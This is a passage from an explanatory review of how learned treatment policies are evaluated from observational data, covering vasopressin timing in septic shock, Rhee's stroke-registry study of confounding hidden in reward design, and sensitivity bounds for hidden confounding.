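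The association persisted among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, so mild cases that never needed the drug don't fully explain it. But its dependence on modelling choices is troubling. Two-hour periods should make matching easier, because a doctor who starts an hour late can still count as agreeing. If the rule had found the right moment for each patient, the benefit should have persisted after such a small change, unless the right moment passes within an hour.

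*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, November 2026), a small study in one intensive care unit, casts further doubt on the method. It compared patients whose doctors had followed the local protocol with those whose doctors had not. The protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and withhold it below that dose. Mortality was 30.6% among the 98 patients treated according to protocol and 52.6% among the other 57. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when treatment departed from the protocol (interval 1.08 to 4.85).

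More than half of the starts that the OVISS rule recommends would break this protocol, because the rule's median dose is 0.20. The comparison therefore favours two conflicting rules. The rules may suit different patients, and de Nadal's estimate is imprecise, with only 30 deaths in each group. Another explanation is that patients whose treatment agrees with a sensible rule tend to be those whose illness follows a manageable course. De Nadal warns of confounding and timing-related bias.

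Researchers still rely on this kind of comparison. In October 2026, the *Journal of Intensive Care* published a study of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. Patients whose care was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean group of 283 and 3.1 more in an American group of 1,011. In Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, notes that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but its results are in units of reward, so they don't confirm the number of days.

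### The 2026 trial

A randomised trial can break the link between vigilance and early treatment. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe one, VASSPR, in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. The trial, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, compared starting vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min.

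The trial randomised hospitals rather than patients. A random draw decided which threshold each hospital used first, and the hospital then switched every month, so the same staff worked under both. The order for vasopressin included the month's threshold, and nurses started the drug when the patient reached it. Doctors could still choose another threshold or no vasopressin. The main analysis compared deaths within 28 days by assigned strategy, regardless of the treatment patients received.

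The result appeared in *JAMA*, and Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported it in October. Among 3,959 adults treated between February 2024 and July 2025, survival, length of hospital stay and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Peltan concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

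The news reports from October and November almost certainly all concern this trial. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), published in November, also describes a randomised study in *JAMA* from Salt Lake City, where Peltan's team is based. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) gives the same numbers of patients and hospitals as Europa Press.

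These reports give no mortality rates, effect size or confidence interval, so the trial's design is the best guide to what it could have missed. Peltan and colleagues expected 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, a difference of 5.4 points. Under the same assumptions, 3,959 patients give the same chance of detecting a difference of just under 4 points. A true reduction of 2 points, which would save one life for every 50 patients, would have reached statistical significance only about 30% of the time.

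### How far the trial tests the rule

VASSPR tested much of the change in practice that the OVISS rule recommends, though not the rule itself. The rule differs most from what doctors did in the patients who never received vasopressin. Patients whose norepinephrine dose peaks between 0.1 and 0.4 would normally receive vasopressin only under the lower threshold. If giving the drug to many more patients, at lower doses of norepinephrine, saved one patient in 20, a trial of this size should probably have detected it, provided that doctors mostly followed the assigned strategy.

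A defender of OVISS can answer that the rule doesn't use a single threshold. A quarter of its recommended starts come at a dose of 0.08 or less, before the early strategy would begin, and another quarter come at 0.45 or more, after the late strategy would begin. The rule also uses the time since shock began, the organ failure score and lactate. On this view, starting early helps some patients and harms others, and a trial of early treatment for all patients measures the average of these effects.

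That is possible only if the effects are large in both directions. Suppose starting early lowers mortality by 10 points in half the patients and raises it by 10 points in the other half. The two strategies then have the same average mortality, and a rule that always picked the better one for each patient would lower mortality by 5 points, roughly the gain that the odds ratio of 0.81 implies. If the effects were 4 points each way, a perfect rule would gain only 2. The rule would also have to identify the two groups correctly from hospital records, where harm from early treatment could easily be mistaken for the effect of being sicker.

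VASST suggested that patients with milder shock benefit more, but it did not show that an early start harms the others. On balance, the trial makes confounding a more likely explanation for much of the OVISS association, but it does not settle whether some patients do better with an early start.

VASSPR's own data could help answer that. The trial randomly assigned each hospital one of the two strategies every month, so the behaviour policy over strategies is known. If a policy chose each patient's threshold from what doctors know at enrolment, about half the patients would have received the threshold it chose. That gives an effective sample of nearly 2,000, before allowing for similarities among patients at the same hospital. Neither vigilance nor the source of infection would confound the comparison. A learning algorithm could also search for such policies, if the analyst kept some of the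 data for testing.

The planned subgroup analyses partly address this. They include age, sex, the source of infection, chronic illness and organ failure outside the circulation. Of the four characteristics that most influence the OVISS rule, they cover only the organ failure score, in a different form, and leave out the time since shock began, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

The data could not validate the OVISS rule itself in this way, because the hour of each start still depended on the patient's condition and on the doctor. The Cleveland Clinic study listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* does not test the rule either, since it also compares early with standard treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. A direct test would randomise whether doctors see its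 recommendations. Because 87% of patients would receive vasopressin under the rule, such a trial should also include a group treated early without it, to separate the benefit of the rule's timing from the effect of giving more vasopressin.

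## Stroke prevention: an apparent gain that came from confounding

After an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain, doctors prescribe drugs to prevent another. Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants make clots less likely in different ways, and statins lower cholesterol. Guidelines leave some choices open, such as how soon to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines whether a learned policy could make these choices better than doctors do, and how an analyst could wrongly conclude that it had. Kihun Rhee, who wrote the paper, works for JLK, a South Korean medical AI company that presumably would have preferred a more favourable result.

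The data cover 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. Each record has two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six drug strategies to choose from. At discharge, 59% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs and 2.5% received an anticoagulant alone. The main outcome is the score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward divides this score by six, so one point on the scale changes the reward by 0.167.

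### Agreement without overlap

Rhee first compared five families of offline learning under a common reward: CQL, BCQ, implicit Q-learning, a decision transformer (a network that predicts actions much as a language model predicts words) and plain imitation. None showed a clear improvement over the doctors. The main tests compared 14 reward designs but used only CQL, so the findings about confounding come from one algorithm.

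CQL penalises actions that doctors seldom took, and its policy agreed with the doctors on 62% of acute decisions and 71% of discharge decisions, so at least a third of the patients, about 15,000, received the recommended treatment for both decisions. Yet the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$.

Rhee attributes this to the policy's tendency to recommend an anticoagulant alone for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. But two decisions with a probability of 2.5% each give a weight of only 1,600, so the estimated behaviour policy must also have been badly wrong for some patients. If both published figures describe the same weights, the average weight was at least 200 billion, when it should be 1. A conservative algorithm does not protect against such errors in the estimated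 behaviour policy.

Capping the weights at 10 did not make the doubly robust estimate reliable. The capped estimate differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain the study was meant to measure. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic method available.

Across about 450 training runs, reading the policy's value directly off the model that had learned it gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q-evaluation did. That model's values include the overestimates that led it to choose the policy's actions, whereas fitted Q-evaluation fits a new model to evaluate a policy that is already fixed.

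### How the gain appeared and disappeared

With a standard reward, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069. Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for early deterioration (a clear worsening of symptoms within 72 hours), and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101. That is about 6% of a Rankin point, equivalent to one patient in 16 improving by a full point.

The next step was to remove prognosis from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's Rankin score from 743 features that excluded treatment, and explained 70% of the variation in scores. The new reward measured only how much better or worse the patient did than predicted.

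| Outcome score | Early-deterioration penalty | Estimated gain (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | +0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.0140) | 0.048 |
| Raw | Raw | +0.0101 (0.0058 to 0.0145) | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed | None | +0.0033 (−0.0011 to 0.0077) | 0.132 |
| Prognosis removed | Raw | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) | |
| Prognosis removed | Prognosis removed | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to 0.0075) | 0.291 |

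The top four rows form a two-by-two comparison that separates the effect of adjusting the outcome from that of adding the penalty. Adjusting the outcome lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 ($p=0.001$). The difference between the two falls was also significant ($p=0.004$). Rhee attributes the larger fall to the penalty putting more information about severity into the reward, because severe strokes cause both early deterioration and poor recovery.

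Adjusting the outcome took the estimate below zero, and adjusting the penalty as well raised it again. The interval for the estimate of −0.0065 excludes zero, so the policy looked harmful by the same standard that had made it look beneficial. An estimate this sensitive to how the reward is defined is poor evidence of benefit, whatever caused the changes.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from 15 training and test runs on overlapping sets of the same patients. When Rhee treated only the three random starting points as independent, the gain of 0.0069 was no longer significant, but the gain of 0.0101 was.

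The same pattern appeared with Rankin scores after one year. Among 35,744 patients, the gain was +0.0133 ($p=0.001$) with the raw score and −0.0004 ($p=0.843$) with prognosis removed. These are mostly the same patients from the same registry, so the result extends the finding to a later outcome but not to other hospitals.

### How severity can pass for a treatment effect

Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. Of 1,000 patients, half have mild strokes and half severe ones. With either drug, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe cases recover. Doctors give B to 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones. Then 460 of the 600 patients on B recover (77%), compared with 240 of the 400 on A (60%).

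An evaluation that ignores severity predicts that 77% of patients would recover if everyone took B, compared with 70% now. If we instead score each patient's recovery minus the recovery rate for patients with the same severity, both drugs average zero and the gain disappears.

Statins may have been the registry's equivalent of drug B. They were involved in 57% of the disagreements between the policy and the doctors. In a separate analysis without reinforcement learning, patients on statins appeared to do better than those not on them, but removing the effect of prognosis reduced this advantage by 75%. Among the 9,900 patients who had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment, it reduced the advantage by 90%.

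There is a complication, however. Removing prognosis should make no difference if the evaluation already adjusts properly for severity. A policy cannot change which patients arrive, so subtracting a prediction $f(x)$ based on their initial condition lowers the value of every policy equally:

$$\big(V(\pi)-\mathbb E[f(x)]\big)-\big(V(\mu)-\mathbb E[f(x)]\big)=V(\pi)-V(\mu).$$

A score that mostly reflects severity therefore does no harm by itself, but it misleads when the evaluation also compares treatments across patients who differ in severity. Missing information may cause such comparisons, since the policy and its evaluation used 421 features while the prognosis model used 743. Errors in the fitted value model may also cause them.

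Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and treats it as distinct from confounding in the choice of treatment. It is probably better understood as poor adjustment for factors that the registry recorded. One could test this directly by giving the evaluation model all the initial measurements and checking whether the gain still depended on the reward.

Other differences between the rewards make the cause harder to isolate. The standard reward includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the adjusted reward omits both. Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, so the rows of the table differ in policy as well as in scoring. The one-year comparison avoids the problem with the extra terms, but it still involves different policies.

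### What the correction may have removed

A prognosis model learns from patients who received treatment, so it can absorb part of the treatment's effect even if treatment is not an input. If nearly everyone with a certain condition takes a statin, the predicted outcome for that condition already includes most of the statin's benefit. Rhee estimated that the correction could remove up to 27% of a real effect, assuming statins help everyone equally.

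Removing 27% of the original gain of 0.0069 would leave 0.0050. The adjusted estimate was 0.0033, but its interval includes 0.0050, so that comparison cannot rule out a real gain. The one-year result is stronger evidence because removing 27% of 0.0133 would leave 0.0097, well above the adjusted interval's upper limit of 0.0040.

The correction may have removed more than 27%, though. Rhee describes the 743 features as available at admission. But the 421 policy features came from the same starting set, and selecting them meant removing length of stay and disability scores at discharge. The description of the prognosis model mentions removing only the treatments. If the discharge scores stayed in, the correction subtracted much of any effect the acute drugs had by discharge.

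Even a correct null result would not rule out a benefit from the policy. The final interval includes the original estimate of 0.0069 and extends to 0.0075, or 4.5% of a Rankin point. Korea has about 105,000 stroke admissions a year, so a gain that size across the country would equal about 4,700 patients a year each improving by a full point.

The outcome may also be a poor test, because these drugs mainly prevent later strokes and three months is a short time to see that effect. Rhee checked recurrence directly in 32,583 patients and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes for any of the treatments compared, though treatment with two antiplatelet drugs was associated with slightly lower mortality.

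A learned policy also had little room to improve care at these hospitals, because more than 80% of their patients with atrial fibrillation already received an anticoagulant, as guidelines advise. A policy might achieve more where care varies more, but the study has no data from such places. It excludes about 4,900 patients with no recorded three-month outcome, whose strokes were more severe on average.

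### Why the E-value missed it

An E-value, like the one in the vasopressin study, measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a result, after allowing for the measured factors (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017, *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*). For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it equals $RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$.

The stroke policy's gain of 0.0101 had a high E-value, 18.37, but this does not rule out confounding by severity. Rhee points out that the E-value concerns unmeasured factors, whereas severity was measured. The calculation assumes that the analyst has adjusted properly for everything measured, so it cannot show that the adjustment failed.

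The calculation has a further flaw. A difference in reward is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with

$$RR=\exp\left(\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{standard error}}\right).$$

This conversion turns a gain of 0.06 points on the Rankin scale into a risk ratio of 9.4. Halving the standard error would raise the E-value from 18 to about 178, even though a confounder of the same strength could still produce the gain. The E-value therefore measures precision more than resistance to confounding. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value.

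Researchers usually convert continuous outcomes with $RR\approx\exp(0.91d)$, where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, as in *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups*. Rankin scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so $d$ is about 0.036 and the E-value is about 1.2. Calculating the E-value this way would have shown that even weak confounding could explain the gain.

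### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these lessons into a checklist for similar studies.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the learner's own values if they are at least twice as large | They were 5 to 131 times larger |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10% | Failed, at 0.21% |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value, but do not treat a high one as sufficient | 18.37 for the largest three-month gain |
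| 4 | Remove prognosis from the reward and evaluate again | The gain was no longer significant |
| 5 | Compare with methods that do not use reinforcement learning | Most of the apparent benefit disappeared there too |
| 6 | Check whether patterns in subgroups persist | A pattern by severity persisted; one by hospital did not |

Subgroup results need the same scrutiny as the main result. Across the 20 hospitals, those whose doctors agreed least with the policy appeared to have the most to gain from it (a correlation of −0.50 between agreement and apparent gain). After the correction, the correlation was close to zero. An administrator relying on the uncorrected results might have singled out the wrong hospitals for improvement.

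Rhee applied the checklist to three highly cited studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none had reported fitted Q-evaluation. That is fair, but the AI Clinician used weighted importance sampling, so the finding that a learner's own values are inflated does not apply to its main estimate. The checklist also has no criterion for stopping the analysis. The stroke study failed step 2 by a factor of 48 and continued with a method that relies more on a model. Rhee drew the steps from this one registry and leaves testing them elsewhere to later research.

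### Bounds under hidden confounding

Removing prognosis can help only with recorded factors. For unrecorded ones, an analyst can assume a limit on their influence and calculate the worst result consistent with that limit, much as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for outcomes beyond a fixed cut-off.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, express the limit as a number $\Gamma$. A hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of receiving a treatment by at most $\Gamma$, compared with the odds suggested by the records. If the records imply an inverse probability of $W=1/\mu$, the true one lies between

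$$1+\frac{W-1}{\Gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\,(W-1).$$

$\Gamma=1$ means there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma=2$, a recorded probability of 50% could really be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The method finds the weights in this range that make a policy look worst relative to a chosen baseline, such as current care, and selects the policy with the best worst case. If no policy reliably beats the baseline, it keeps the baseline.

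In the example with drugs A and B, suppose nobody recorded severity. Always giving B then appears to raise recovery by 6.7 percentage points. In the worst case, it raises recovery by 4.0 points if $\Gamma=1.2$, makes no difference if $\Gamma$ is about 1.5, and lowers recovery by nearly 5 points if $\Gamma=2$. Data from more patients would not narrow this range. The odds of receiving B are 4 to 1 for mild cases and 1.5 to 1 overall, so severity changes the odds by a factor of more than 1.5. An analyst who allowed for that much confounding would reject the apparent gain.

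Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone therapy after the menopause, where observational research had suggested a 40% to 50% reduction in heart disease and a randomised trial then found harm. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial treatment benefit whose size they varied. For moderate benefits, ordinary methods produced policies that did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method's policies achieved some improvement at suitable values of $\Gamma$. When the benefit was large, the cautious policies treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary ones.

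$\Gamma$ is hard to choose because it cannot be estimated from the records. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded factor in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most factors changed the odds by no more than about 20%, but age changed them more. This gives a sensible limit if the hidden factors are no stronger than the typical recorded one. That assumption would be risky in stroke care, where severity is likely to be the most important factor.

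Hidden confounding can bias estimates more when a policy involves several decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the actions have no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the rest always have a bad one. At each decision, doctors choose a certain action 59% of the time for patients with the trait and 41% of the time for the others. Always choosing that action would lead to good outcomes for 50% of patients. Even with unlimited records, the estimate is 59% after one decision, 67% after two and 97% after ten.

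Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors influence only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. In a simulation, their bounds showed that early antibiotics were better for any $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the returns by $\Gamma$, stopped being informative at $\Gamma$ = 1.75.

However, severity or frailty usually influences more than one decision. Kallus and Zhou calculate the tightest bounds that the data support for long-running sequences of decisions in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020). But *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when hidden factors persist over time. With such bounds, a hospital would often keep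 its current practice.

### Precise and still wrong

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, warn that large studies can produce "precisely inaccurate" estimates. Keeping a learned policy close to observed practice carries the same risk, because it reduces the variance of an estimate without removing confounding. The table again uses drugs A and B, which work equally well, and an evaluation that ignores severity.

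| Learned policy gives B to | Effective sample (of 1,000) | True gain | Estimated gain | Standard error, 1,000 records | Standard error, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (as in practice) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 960 | 0 | 1.7 points | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 857 | 0 | 3.3 points | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 600 | 0 | 6.7 points | 1.2 | 0.12 |

A policy closer to practice has a smaller false gain, which limits the harm from adopting it. But the standard error shrinks in the same proportion. With 1,000 records, the false gain is between five and six standard errors for all three departures from practice, so all three gains look equally significant in a statistical test. With 100,000 records, the false gain is more than fifty standard errors.

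A learned policy can even match the recorded treatment probabilities exactly and still do worse than the doctors. Suppose drug B suits 60% of patients and drug A suits the rest, and doctors learn which drug suits each patient from a conversation they don't record. Patients recover 80% of the time on the drug that suits them and 60% of the time on the other. The doctors prescribe the suitable drug, so 80% of their patients recover. A learned policy that gives B to a random 60% of patients, and A to the rest, has the same recorded probabilities as the doctors, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample is the whole log. The policy's estimated recovery rate is therefore 80%, but only about 70% of patients would recover under it.
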